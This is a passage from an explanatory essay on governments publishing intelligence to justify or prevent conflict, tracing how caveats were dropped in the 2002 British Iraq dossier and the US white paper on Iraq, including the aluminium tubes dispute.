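# Publishing intelligence to justify or prevent conflict: Iraq, Ukraine and claims about rival AI

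## What does it mean for a government to publish intelligence on purpose?

Strategic declassification is the authorised release of secret intelligence to serve a policy aim. Governments gather intelligence mainly for their own ministers, generals and diplomats, and they guard it closely because a rival who learns what they know can often work out how they know it. Occasionally they decide that the information will be more useful if made public. In 1962 Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, showed delegates spy-plane photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. In 2002 and 2003 the British and American governments used intelligence in public to argue that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but they found no stockpiles after they invaded. In the winter of 2021–22 the two governments warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, which it then did. The US government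 has since made public claims about chip smuggling and model copying by Chinese AI companies, and outsiders again have to take some of the evidence on trust.

The word "intelligence" covers several kinds of published material. *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* (Dylan and Maguire, 2022) distinguishes raw intelligence, such as a satellite image or a recorded phone call, from finished intelligence, a report in which analysts weigh the raw material. A third category, "intelligence-led communications", consists of statements of findings based on such a report, and these make up most of what the public receives.

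### From report to public claim

Two imaginary countries, Sylvania and Freedonia, can illustrate the steps. They come from a paper by the National Intelligence University (2024), an American government college for intelligence staff. Suppose a captain in Sylvania's army tells his foreign handler that a friend on the general staff expects an attack on Freedonia this week. That is the raw report. The handler also knows, though the captain did not mention it, that the news is second-hand, that the captain has been wrong before, and that he likes being paid.

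Analysts then compare the report with whatever else they have. Satellite images show tanks near the border, but Sylvania holds exercises there every spring. The analysts conclude that an invasion is likely, with moderate confidence, and one agency dissents because it expects another exercise. *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets for all American intelligence agencies, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, including access, motive and possible bias. They must also separate information from assumption, consider other explanations and tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. The UK government likewise expects its analysts to identify assumptions and include contradictory information where it matters to the judgement. Even so, the assessment now describes the captain only with a phrase like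 "a source with indirect access".

Then a minister announces, "Our intelligence shows that Sylvania is about to invade." The minister has left out the friend on the general staff, the word "likely", the moderate confidence, the spring exercises and the dissenting agency. The minister need not have lied. Some of these omissions protect the captain's life and others only make the claim stronger, but listeners can't tell which are which. Huminski (2023), in *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence*, observes that policymakers often omit caveats about how uncertain or thinly sourced a judgement is. The best-known case is the British dossier of September 2002 on Iraq.

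Caveats can also be lost after a government publishes them. In January 2025 the CIA's new director, John Ratcliffe, ordered the release of a judgement on the origin of COVID-19. CBS News reported that the agency's spokesperson gave the caveats in full, saying that the CIA assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, and considered both plausible. The Daily Mail's headline, which Science Feedback rated a misrepresentation, began "CIA now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab". An honest release must include the caveats, but others may not repeat them.

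### "Likely", and how sure the analysts are

The CIA spokesperson's sentence contained two measures of doubt that most readers treat as one. Likelihood is the chance that a statement is true, and confidence is how strong the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate are.

Ordinary words convey likelihood poorly. In his 1964 CIA essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalled a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed the wording, they gave figures ranging from 20 to 80 per cent. The British and American governments now tie their terms to ranges of probability. The British ranges below come from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), and the American ranges come from the ODNI standards.

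| British term | Approximate chance | American term | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to 5% | Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–75% | Likely, probable | 55–80% |
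| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The British and American scales for expressing probability nearly match, but an event with a 42 per cent chance is "a realistic possibility" on the British scale and "unlikely" on the American one. A newspaper reader would probably not guess that the two phrases can describe the same estimate.

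Analysts rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low. In Britain the rating depends on the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex or fast-moving the subject is. The rating matters because an estimate based on little evidence can change sharply when new evidence arrives. Suppose one person tosses a bent coin 1,000 times and sees 700 heads, while another tosses it ten times and sees seven. Both put the chance of heads at 70 per cent. If the next three tosses are tails, the first person's estimate stays just under 70 per cent, while the second person's drops to 54.

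"Likely" with high confidence resembles the thousand tosses. A government can plan around it because one more report will probably not change the judgment. "Likely" with low confidence gives the same odds, but they may change a lot next week, which is a reason to collect more information first or to prefer steps that are easy to reverse. If waiting would be disastrous, however, a government may have to act on thin evidence. In the COVID-19 case, Fortune (2025) said the low rating indicated deficient, inconclusive or contradictory evidence, and reported that the CIA had reached its view through fresh analysis of existing intelligence.

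American intelligence analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. The CIA's public statement combined them in one sentence, though the rule covers analysts' products and not press statements.

Probability and confidence are hard to separate in practice. The National Intelligence University's 2019 staff paper points out that the same factors affect both, since weak sources should also make an analyst less certain of the event. In its examples, an analyst could reasonably judge with moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade", but not with low confidence that "Sylvania almost certainly will invade", because such poor evidence couldn't justify odds of 95 per cent. American agencies have also disagreed about the criteria for confidence, and analysts seem to choose "moderate" by default, so a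 rating is of little use without a sentence explaining it.

### Who may release it, and by what route

In an authorised release, an official with the power to disclose the intelligence approves its publication, and the government puts its name to it. Journalists and historians can later hold the government to what it said. When an unnamed official briefs reporters, it is less clear whether the government stands behind the claims. After the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi disappeared in Istanbul in October 2018, Turkish officials anonymously gave reporters highly detailed conclusions, as CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, noted. The officials got their account into print, but Ankara could still distance itself from it. An unauthorised leak is often against the government's interests. Jack Teixeira, an American air national guardsman, went to prison for posting classified papers on the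 war in Ukraine to an online chat group.

Newspaper readers may be unable to tell an approved briefing from a leak. Seto (2022), in *Weaponized Disclosure of Intelligence in the Russia-Ukraine War*, calls the material on Russian troops that the Washington Post published in December 2021 "declassified" in his text and "leaked" in his table.

In the United States, the president heads the classification system and can release what he likes. Dylan and Maguire recount that Donald Trump, in his first term, published a satellite image of an Iranian site so sharp that it raised fears about exposing advanced American capabilities. The executive order that Barack Obama signed in 2009 also gave the power to declassify information to the official who had classified it, that official's successor or supervisor, and people the head of the agency had authorised in writing. It let the Director of National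 Intelligence declassify material on intelligence sources and methods after consulting the agency concerned. Even so, decisions about releases with large consequences tend to be referred to more senior officials. Before the invasion of Ukraine, most senior intelligence and military officials thought the decision belonged to President Biden, according to *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026).

Britain has no close equivalent of that order. The body that produces a document sets its classification and can lower it, and ministers decide whether to publish, normally with the agencies' agreement. In 2013 the government published an assessment by the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which agrees intelligence assessments for ministers, of chemical weapons use in Syria. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for officials to disclose protected intelligence without "lawful authority", which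 for a Crown servant means acting in accordance with official duty. An official who passes on an approved text unasked may therefore be committing an offence, even though a press officer can lawfully read it out.

### The disclosure dilemma

A government that has the power to publish intelligence may still have good reason not to. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that states often want to reveal other states' violations of international rules but hold back for fear of exposing their sources and methods, which are the people, intercepts and technical means that produced the information. Releasing evidence more widely can win a government more support, but it also gives the target more clues about where the evidence came from.

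Seto explains that the content and timing of a release can be enough for the target to trace the source, and that mere suspicion may set off a hunt for traitors or a change of codes. In 1927 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, broke off relations with Moscow and quoted decrypted Soviet telegrams in Parliament to prove espionage. He made his case, but the Soviet government switched to ciphers that British codebreakers could not read. Ten years earlier Britain had been more careful with the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany's foreign minister offered to support Mexican claims on American territory. Britain shared the decrypted text privately with Washington and made it possible for President Wilson to publish it without alerting Germany to the codebreaking.

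Officials can soften the dilemma by publishing a conclusion without the evidence, or by pointing to a commercial satellite image that shows what a secret source had already told them. Carnegie and Carson propose handing the material to an international organisation that can analyse it, act on it and keep it secret. They develop the idea for nuclear inspection in a later chapter in *Nuclear Proliferation* (Carnegie and Carson, 2020). Each of these options protects the source by giving the public less to examine. Seto thinks this problem grows as agencies release more claims with little support, because the audience can judge the claims only by the agencies' past record, and a few mistakes can make that record too weak to rely on.

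Publishing intelligence also carries risks beyond the loss of a source. Writing about Israel in *First an Inch, then a Mile*, Riemer (2022) lists weakened deterrence, escalation, ridicule and the politicisation of intelligence. The public also sees only what officials select. Israelis whom Riemer interviewed for an earlier study thought the disclosures made up a negligible share of the state's secrets.

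### Four aims, and what each one needs

Whether the benefits of publishing intelligence outweigh the drawbacks depends on whose behaviour the government hopes to change. A single release can serve several aims, but each aim favours different wording.

A government seeking consent for a policy uses the reputation of its intelligence agencies to support its case. Researchers at the NATO StratCom COE, a centre for the study of strategic communications, note that a reference to intelligence gives a political message credibility by itself. The government needs an audience that trusts the agencies and a claim simple enough to repeat, and both needs encourage officials to drop the caveats. The claim can work even if it is false, at least until after the vote. Because of this danger, the British inquiry under Lord Butler into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction recommended, in a passage Huminski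 quotes, that governments draw clearer lines between assessment and advocacy.

Allies are harder to persuade because they have their own analysts. Governments usually warn them in private, since a warning has to come early and include enough detail for those analysts to test it. Private warnings can still fail to persuade. Before the Iraq war, the Bush administration used intelligence to lobby Jean Chrétien of Canada and Jacques Chirac of France, but neither country joined the invasion. Publishing intelligence adds pressure from allied newspapers and parliaments, but the public version usually contains less evidence than a closed briefing.

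Prebuttal means exposing an adversary's expected false story before the adversary tells it. The story often involves a false flag, an attack staged to look like the other side's work. The advantage comes from going first, so officials must clear the information for release quickly. The warning must also be specific enough for people to recognise the story when they hear it, and it helps if the adversary cares about having a pretext. If the adversary abandons the plan, outsiders see nothing happen and cannot tell whether the warning worked or was wrong.

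Coercive disclosure is the publication of intelligence about an adversary's activity in order to make it stop. Riemer and Sobelman, both veterans of Israeli military intelligence, call the release itself an "informational threat" in *Coercive Disclosure* (2019). The adversary learns that its secret is out and that whoever found a hidden site could also bomb it. The discloser doesn't need to make an explicit threat, though a record of past strikes makes the implied one easier to believe. Publication is harder to ignore than a private message because it also reaches the adversary's partners, rivals and citizens. The discloser can release a little at a time, increasing the pressure until the behaviour changes.

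Their main example dates from September 2018, when Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, showed the United Nations a map of Beirut with three sites where, he said, the armed group Hezbollah was converting rockets into precision missiles. Hezbollah emptied the sites within days, according to an Israeli intelligence official, and had to find new ones, but it continued the programme. Israel had delayed the project, but had much less success in getting other countries to press Iran and Hezbollah to abandon it.

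So the method works best when the activity depends on secrecy and the adversary has something to lose from exposure. Riemer and Sobelman (2023) accept that it can fail, or succeed only in part, against an opponent that is determined or can withstand public and international pressure. Seto argues more bluntly that exposure cannot deter a state that has already decided on open war. In *The effectiveness of coercive intelligence disclosure*, Riemer and Podeh (2026) studied Israel's campaign in the early 1960s against German scientists working on Egypt's missiles. They concluded that such campaigns may fall short, have unintended effects, or harm the diplomatic relations of the state that starts them.

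## How did the British dossier of September 2002 differ from the intelligence behind it?

On 24 September 2002 the British government published *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction: The Assessment of the British Government*, and Parliament met in emergency session the same day to debate it. The dossier repeated many of the claims in the intelligence given to ministers but removed much of the doubt. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) had never produced a public document before. Tony Blair, the prime minister, called publication unprecedented in his foreword, and readers had reason to think they were seeing what ministers saw.

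### Who wanted it, and who wrote it

In February 2002 officials began a paper on weapons programmes in Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Libya. They narrowed it to Iraq in March and put it on hold in July. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), which Sir John Chilcot chaired, found that several people who read the drafts that summer were unimpressed. John Williams, the Foreign Office's press secretary, thought the evidence too thin to convince the public. The Foreign Office's Middle East director wrote that the draft gave little new reason to abandon containment, and that the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) agreed with him.

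Blair decided to go ahead anyway, and on 3 September he announced that the dossier would appear within weeks. He later spoke of "a tremendous clamour" for the evidence, though Chilcot's inquiry concluded that the urgency and certainty of the government's own statements had fuelled the demand.

Two days later Alastair Campbell, Blair's director of communications, chaired a meeting where participants agreed on a new structure and decided that the dossier had to contain "real intelligence material". He wrote in his diary that it "had to be revelatory". John Scarlett, the JIC's chairman, wanted written confirmation that he had sole charge of the drafting. Campbell sent him a minute on 9 September saying that the dossier must "be, and be seen to be" the work of Scarlett's team, because its credibility depended on that. Campbell would lead a group advising on presentation, and Scarlett would decide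 which of its suggestions to accept.

The Assessments Staff, the Cabinet Office analysts who write the JIC's papers, drafted the dossier. SIS, GCHQ (the eavesdropping agency), the Foreign Office and the Defence Intelligence Staff (the Ministry of Defence's own analysts) all contributed. The team worked quickly, circulating four drafts between 10 and 20 September. An email in the Ministry of Defence's *Iraq Dossier* papers shows officials replying on the evening of 16 September to questions the drafters had sent that afternoon. The JIC agreed the content, and Scarlett also consulted its members on Blair's foreword.

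### The assessment hardened first

The dossier is hard to compare with "the intelligence" because the JIC's view changed while the dossier was being written. In March 2002 the committee had called the intelligence on Iraq's weapons "sporadic and patchy". On 21 August it said it knew little about Iraq's chemical and biological work since late 1998. A Defence Intelligence Staff study that month said Iraq could, if it chose, start making mustard gas at any time and nerve agents within weeks.

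The JIC met on 4 September to discuss a new paper on how Iraq might use chemical and biological weapons. Julian Miller, who ran the Assessments Staff, told Chilcot's inquiry that the draft was full of "caveated language". One member argued that the committee should be very clear with ministers, and the others agreed. In the first of the Key Judgements in its final assessment, dated 9 September, the committee stated flatly that Iraq had a chemical and biological weapons capability and that Saddam Hussein was prepared to use it. Further down, the committee warned that "intelligence remains limited" and that much of the paper rested on judgement. Miller said the committee intended this difference.

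New reports had encouraged this firmness. Lord Butler's inquiry, which reported in 2004, counted four influential ones from three sources. One source passed on the words of several informants, most of whom assumed that Iraq had chemical weapons without first-hand knowledge. Another sent two reports citing "common knowledge" in his circle that production was under way, and the second largely repeated the first. The JIC treated the third source's report, on mobile laboratories, as confirming earlier reporting from a foreign agency's source, but Butler's committee thought the two were merely compatible.

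One source got his news from a friend, but the Assessments Staff may not have known this, because they usually saw little about a source beyond a label such as "established and reliable". Scarlett told Chilcot's inquiry that just before the war he was still asking how many separate lines of reporting there were. The JIC also did not mention a passage in one report suggesting that most Iraqi leaders doubted they could use the weapons at all. The classified paper was therefore already more certain than its evidence justified before anyone adapted it for the public.

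### Forty-five minutes

The most famous claim in the dossier came from an established SIS source who was quoting other people. It appeared in one sentence in the body of the assessment and was not among the Key Judgements, but it appeared four times in the dossier: once in the foreword, once in the executive summary and twice in the main text.

| Where it appeared | Wording |
|---|---|
| JIC assessment, 9 September | Munitions "could be with military units and ready for firing within 20-45 minutes" |
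| First draft of the dossier, 10 September | Iraq "could deploy such weapons within 45 minutes of the order" |
| Published foreword | Military planning "allows for some of the WMD to be ready within 45 minutes" |
| Published executive summary | "Some of these weapons are deployable within 45 minutes" |
| Published main text | The Iraqi military "are able to deploy these weapons within 45 minutes" |

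The dossier changed "could be" to "are able to", at least in its main text. It also dropped the lower figure of 20 minutes, which if anything made the claim milder. The important change was from "munitions" held by military units to "weapons" or "WMD", words that cover anything from a mortar bomb to a long-range missile. The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), a group of parliamentarians that oversees the agencies, found that analysts had understood the report to be about battlefield munitions and their movement to the front. It said the drafters should have made this plain. The published claim appeared in a list that also included missiles able to reach Cyprus, and a reader could easily have connected the two.

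The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee concluded in *The Decision to go to War in Iraq* (2003) that a claim from "a single, uncorroborated source" did not deserve such prominence. Butler's committee went further and held, as The Independent reported, that the JIC should not have included the report in either the dossier or its own classified assessment without stating what it was believed to refer to. The classified assessment therefore lacked this context too, but ministers, unlike newspaper readers, could have asked the JIC about it. SIS withdrew the report in September 2004.

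### Production, and who might be attacked

Analysts wrote on 9 September that recent intelligence "indicates" that Iraq was producing chemical and biological weapons. Elsewhere in the same paper, they left open whether Iraq's available weapons dated from before the 1991 Gulf War or were produced later. In the dossier's executive summary, the drafters wrote "we judge" that Iraq had continued production. Blair wrote in the foreword that he believed the assessed intelligence had established this "beyond doubt". The wording became more certain at each step, but the underlying reports had not changed enough to explain it.

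The dossier left out several details from the intelligence. The JIC had said that making the nerve agents sarin and VX would depend heavily on hidden stocks of ingredient chemicals of unknown size, and that it did not know where the production sites were. The dossier stated neither point explicitly. One intelligence report suggested that Iraq had "lost" the ability to build missile warheads that would spread chemical or biological agents, and might need six months to recover it. In the corresponding passage of the dossier, the drafters judged that Iraq had the necessary expertise.

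The dossier also left out a judgment that bore directly on the danger to Britain. The JIC thought Saddam unlikely to use these weapons before an attack on Iraq, since doing so would increase support for American action. The executive summary said instead that he did not regard them "only as weapons of last resort". Butler's committee excused the difference because the assessment dealt only with what would happen in a war, while the dossier described Iraq's weapons in general. That explains the omission, but a reader deciding whether Iraq had to be confronted soon would surely have wanted to know that analysts did not expect Saddam to use the weapons unless Iraq was attacked.

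### Uranium from Africa

The drafters knew that the nuclear evidence was the weakest. In March the JIC had judged that Iraq was pursuing a nuclear weapons programme "although there is very little intelligence". Campbell recorded Scarlett warning the meeting of 5 September that there was very little on the subject. The published dossier said Iraq was continuing to work on nuclear weapons but left out the warning. It did make clear that Iraq could not produce a nuclear weapon while sanctions remained effective.

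The uranium claim became stronger and then weaker as the drafts changed. Chilcot's inquiry quotes an August version that cited "compelling evidence" that Iraq had sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa. In the 10 September draft, this became a claim that Iraq had "purchased large quantities of uranium ore". By publication the drafters had gone back to "sought", a much weaker claim because a country can seek uranium without getting any.

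Even so, the Foreign Affairs Committee thought the sentence should have been qualified. By July 2003 investigators had exposed documents about an Iraqi purchase from Niger as forgeries. The British government said it had relied on other evidence, and the MPs found it "very odd indeed" that ministers were still reviewing that evidence eight months later. Butler's committee was more satisfied. It accepted that Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999 and that Britain had intelligence from several sources suggesting they wanted uranium, but it did not find conclusive evidence of a purchase. The final wording of this claim was closer to the evidence than an earlier draft had been, so the drafting did not consistently increase exaggeration.

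### "Beyond doubt"

Blair wrote that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam had continued to produce chemical and biological weapons, was still trying to develop nuclear weapons, and had extended the range of his missiles. Chilcot's inquiry concluded that the intelligence had not established either of the first two claims beyond doubt. It blamed the JIC as well as Blair, because Downing Street had sent the foreword to Scarlett for the committee's views and the committee had not objected to the phrase. The JIC had a duty to protect its own integrity because it had put its name to a document meant for a fierce public argument.

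The drafters replaced the JIC's general warnings about thin evidence with gentler ones. The JIC had told ministers that it had little intelligence, while the public read that intelligence "cannot tell us about everything" but gave "a fuller picture", and that protecting sources limited the detail the government could publish. These statements were true, but Butler's committee pointed out that people might take them to mean that fuller and firmer intelligence lay behind the text. PBS (2004) reported the committee's view that Blair had strengthened this impression by calling the intelligence picture "extensive, detailed and authoritative" in Parliament.

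### What the inquiries concluded

Five official inquiries examined the dossier between 2003 and 2016. None found that Blair's staff had improperly forced claims into it, but the inquiries did not all review the same papers or address the same question.

The Foreign Affairs Committee reported first, in July 2003. Ministers had refused it direct access to JIC assessments and had only read some extracts to it. It concluded that the dossier's claims were "in all probability well founded" on the intelligence available at the time, but that the language was in places more assertive than is usual in intelligence documents. It found that ministers had not misled Parliament and that Campbell had not exerted improper influence, though it objected to his chairing a meeting on an intelligence matter. It dismissed the charge of political meddling partly because it found no reliable evidence that intelligence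 staff had complained about the text.

The newspaper Dawn reported that a former defence intelligence official told Lord Hutton's inquiry in September 2003 of fears that some of the dossier's statements on chemical weapons production were too strong. That month the ISC, which had examined the supporting intelligence in private, found that nobody had put political pressure on the JIC or compromised its impartiality. But it said the dossier should have included the uncertainties, and noted that the Key Judgements of 9 September 2002 had not highlighted them either.

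Hutton investigated the death of David Kelly, a government weapons expert who killed himself after being identified as the source of a BBC story. The BBC had reported that Downing Street ordered the dossier "sexed up" and probably knew the 45-minute claim was wrong. In January 2004 Hutton rejected those allegations. He found that the JIC had fully approved the text and that the dossier contained nothing the government knew or believed to be false. He expressly left aside whether the intelligence was reliable.

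Butler's committee compared the dossier with the assessments. It saw no evidence of deliberate embellishment and thought most statements fairly reflected past JIC judgements. But it called the loss of the JIC's warnings "a serious weakness", and it thought that writing a document for political advocacy had strained the JIC's neutrality. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004) also noted the criticism of SIS for not properly checking its human sources, which was a fault in the intelligence rather than its presentation.

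The Chilcot inquiry, which had the widest remit of the five, reported twelve years later. It found no evidence that anyone had improperly included intelligence or that Downing Street had improperly influenced the text. Its harshest finding on the dossier concerned the phrase "beyond doubt". It also warned that, because many people believed the government had overstated its evidence, later governments could find it harder to win support when they relied on inferences from intelligence.

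### Was it deception?

The inquiries did not rule out that the dossier was deceptive even if nobody inserted a false report. In *Report X Marks the Spot*, the British academics Herring and Robinson (2014) argue that it deceived by omission and distortion. They distinguish informing people from persuading them, and honest persuasion from deceptive persuasion. A writer can deceive without lying, they say, by withholding information the audience needs or by exaggerating the strength of the evidence. They believe that many of the people who worked on the dossier made its claims as strong as they could while knowing that the intelligence supported less.

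Herring and Robinson's main evidence is "Report X", which reached SIS after the JIC had finished its 9 September assessment. In it, a new source claimed that Iraq had accelerated chemical and biological production and was building more facilities. SIS did not show the report to the Defence Intelligence Staff's chemical weapons experts, who might have questioned it, and withdrew it as unreliable in July 2003. Butler's committee admitted that the report had led the dossier to make a stronger statement on chemical production than the available intelligence justified. But the committee also wrote that the dossier's judgements went "to (although not beyond)" the outer limits of the intelligence. Herring and Robinson call this a contradiction, and it is hard to see how both findings can be true of chemical production.

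Blair defends the dossier by saying it accurately reported intelligence that turned out to be wrong. There is good evidence that the people involved believed Iraq had the weapons. Even Williams, who disliked the project, had "no inkling" that Iraq might no longer possess them, and he recalled nobody raising the possibility in front of Jack Straw, the foreign secretary. Herring and Robinson reply that sincerely believing in the weapons does not excuse misdescribing the evidence for them.

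The participants also disagreed about what the dossier was for. Scarlett told Hutton that it was not designed "to make a case for anything". Butler's committee thought the government wanted support for firmer enforcement of Iraqi disarmament, but not for one particular course of action. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, had read it as a case for inspections. Major General Michael Laurie, who had held a senior post in the Defence Intelligence Staff, told Chilcot's inquiry that the dossier's purpose was precisely to make a case for war.

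Scarlett's description fits the documents least well. In July 2002 Blair wrote to President Bush that "we still need to make the case" and that the weapons evidence, combined with Iraq's nuclear efforts and perhaps a link to al-Qaeda, would be "hugely persuasive over here". Chilcot's inquiry found that the dossier was meant to win support for urgent action to disarm Iraq. This finding does not go as far as Laurie's account, because in September the government was also pursuing a route through the United Nations. But a document arguing that containment had failed would clearly also be useful if that route failed.

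The drafting record gives Herring and Robinson a good deal of support. In August a Ministry of Defence official replied to an Assessments Staff request "to make the public paper more exciting". The ministry's emails also contained a warning that a "big assembly building does not automatically make large missiles". In mid-September, according to papers released to Hutton, Campbell pointed out that the main text was weaker than the summary because it said the Iraqi military "may" be able to deploy weapons within 45 minutes. Scarlett answered that he had tightened the language. The published dossier omitted "may", although the assessment had used "could".

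Other papers suggest the opposite. Campbell told Scarlett that nothing should appear in the dossier unless Scarlett and the agencies were "100 percent happy" with it, and that the government should admit the picture could never be complete. The 45-minute claim was in the JIC's assessment before it appeared in the dossier, and the Foreign Affairs Committee found that Campbell had no part in its inclusion. The drafters also removed the claim that Iraq had purchased uranium.

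The drafts best support the view that officials sincerely believed Iraq had the weapons but gave the public a misleading account of how strong their evidence was. The drafters had the caveats in front of them and left many out while senior officials were asking for more striking material, so the dossier is unlikely to have been just an honest summary of mistaken intelligence. But the drafts do not show anyone adding a claim he believed to be false. Whether this was deception depends on how far officials intended to give a false impression. The evidence of intent is fairly strong for the wording of the 45-minute claim, because somebody noticed a qualification and asked about it, and it then disappeared.

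### The February 2003 dossier

The government's next effort, a paper released on 3 February 2003, was much cruder. A communications unit that reported to Campbell produced the paper, which covered Iraq's apparatus of "concealment, deception and intimidation". The unit copied much of it without acknowledgement from published work by Ibrahim al-Marashi, a student and writer on Iraqi affairs, and altered some of his text without marking the changes. Glen Rangwala, an academic, exposed the copying on an email discussion list two days after the paper's release.

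Blair had described the February paper to the House of Commons as "further intelligence". The Foreign Affairs Committee accepted that nobody had told him where it came from, but found that he had misrepresented its status and so made matters worse. The September drafters had removed warnings from secret assessments, whereas the February paper used an academic's published work, which Blair presented as new intelligence. The nickname "dodgy dossier" was first given to the September document but came to refer mainly to the February one. The committee judged the February paper "almost wholly counter-productive" because it also damaged the credibility of the government's other documents on Iraq.

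## How did the United States make its public case against Iraq?

On 4 October 2002, ten days after the British dossier appeared, the CIA released a 28-page white paper called *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*. Congress was due to vote on war the following week. On 1 October, the American intelligence agencies had approved a classified National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) of about 90 pages on the same subject. An NIE gives the agencies' joint judgement on a question and records any dissents. Members of Congress could read the estimate, but the public had only the white paper.

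### The estimate and the white paper

Work on the white paper had started first, after the White House's National Security Council asked for it in May 2002. Paul Pillar, the intelligence officer who supervised the early drafts, later said its purpose was to make a stronger case for war to the American public, according to the National Security Archive (2010), a research group in Washington. The agencies began the NIE only in September, after senators requested one, and finished it in under three weeks, although such estimates commonly take months. Officials then attached its main judgements to the white paper.

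They changed the wording as they did so. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compares the two texts, as does the Senate Intelligence Committee's July 2004 report on the agencies' work. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* includes several of the committee's examples.

| Subject | Classified NIE | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons programmes | "We judge that Iraq has continued" them | "Iraq has continued" them |
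| Biological agents | "We judge" that Iraq has some | Iraq "has some" |
| Making chemical agents | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four named agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production", "probably including" the same four |
| Chemical stocks | "Although we have little specific information", probably 100 to 500 metric tons | "Probably" a "few hundred metric tons" |
| Possible use of biological agents | By bombs, missiles, sprayers and covert operatives | The same list, with "potentially against the U.S. homeland" added |

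The white paper also obscured dissent within the intelligence agencies. The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) had written that the evidence showed "at most, a limited Iraqi nuclear reconstitution effort". The white paper gave only the view of "most analysts", so readers could not tell that an entire agency disagreed. It omitted a footnote in which Air Force intelligence, which had the main responsibility for assessing drone technology, disputed that Iraq's drones were probably meant to spread biological agents. It also omitted a box giving the agencies' confidence in each judgement, including their low confidence in predicting when Saddam Hussein would use his weapons or whether he might share them with al-Qaeda.

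Intelligence officials told the committee's staff that they had cut "we judge" and "we assess" for stylistic reasons, because the white paper was supposed to represent the whole government. That might explain why they dropped "we", but they could have kept the uncertainty by writing "US agencies judge". Nor does it explain the missing dissents or the added words about the homeland. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told the committee he did not know who had added those words.

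Senator John D. Rockefeller, the committee's senior Democrat, said the changes all made Iraq seem more dangerous. He was nearly right, but the Carnegie Endowment also found alarming claims that the white paper left out, such as a judgement that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents.

The NIE was itself too confident. Its opening judgement stated, without the qualifier "we assess", that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons. The Senate committee found, in conclusions reproduced by the website OnTheIssues, that the claim about biological weapons overstated what the agencies knew. The full estimate did include dissents, but few senators read it. Brooks Jackson of FactCheck.org cites counts of six and 22 out of 100 senators. Hillary Clinton and John McCain, who both voted for the war, later admitted that they had not read the full estimate.

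### The aluminium tubes

Most agencies believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, and their main evidence was an order for metal tubes. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed inside a tube called a rotor. The heavier atoms move outwards, which lets engineers collect gas richer in the lighter uranium-235 that a bomb needs. A country has to run thousands of these machines to make enough for a weapon.

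David Albright, a physicist who runs a research institute in Washington, had publicly criticised the administration's claims about Iraq's aluminium tubes before the war. In *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (2003), he traced the order for them from Baghdad to a trading company in Jordan and then to a Chinese factory. Iraq wanted 60,000 tubes made of a strong alloy, 7075-T6, each 900 millimetres long and 81 millimetres across, with walls 3.3 millimetres thick. American and Jordanian officials seized the first container, which held about 2,000, in 2001. UN resolutions barred Iraq from importing such tubes without supervision, whatever their purpose, so the illegal purchase did not show what Iraq wanted them for.

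The CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought the tubes were centrifuge rotors. The Energy Department, whose laboratories employed the government's centrifuge specialists, believed they were bodies for a small artillery rocket, the Nasser 81. The *Case Study* in the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, which President Bush had appointed, sets out both arguments in detail.

| Feature | Read as centrifuge parts | Read as rocket bodies |
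|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Strong enough for a rotor | Fourteen countries used it in rockets, and so had Iraq |
| Dimensions | Similar to some early designs, after cutting and thinning | Identical to the Nasser 81 |
| Precision | Tighter than rockets need | Looser than centrifuges usually need, and inexperienced engineers often over-specify |
| Price | Up to $17.50 each, which suggested a high priority | An American firm quoted $19.27 for less precise tubes |
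| Quantity | Enough for a huge enrichment plant | Far more than any such plant would plausibly use |

All the agencies agreed that Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges, and the CIA stressed this agreement when it briefed policymakers. But the agencies disagreed about what Iraq intended to use them for. A dual-use purchase is evidence of a weapons programme only if a country with such a programme would be more likely to make it than a country without one. An Iraqi rocket factory would have ordered exactly these tubes. A centrifuge engineer would have had to cut them, thin the walls and probably strip off the coating, and the resulting machine would have been worse than what Iraq had built by 1990. He would also have needed tens of thousands of bearings and end caps, and nobody had detected orders for those.

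The analysts could have checked the rocket explanation more thoroughly. In 1996 Iraq had declared to international inspectors that it used this alloy in rockets. The Army's conventional weapons experts, who told the CIA that the tubes were poor choices for rockets, did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, CIA analysts called this a cover story. The WMD Commission concluded that the analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved".

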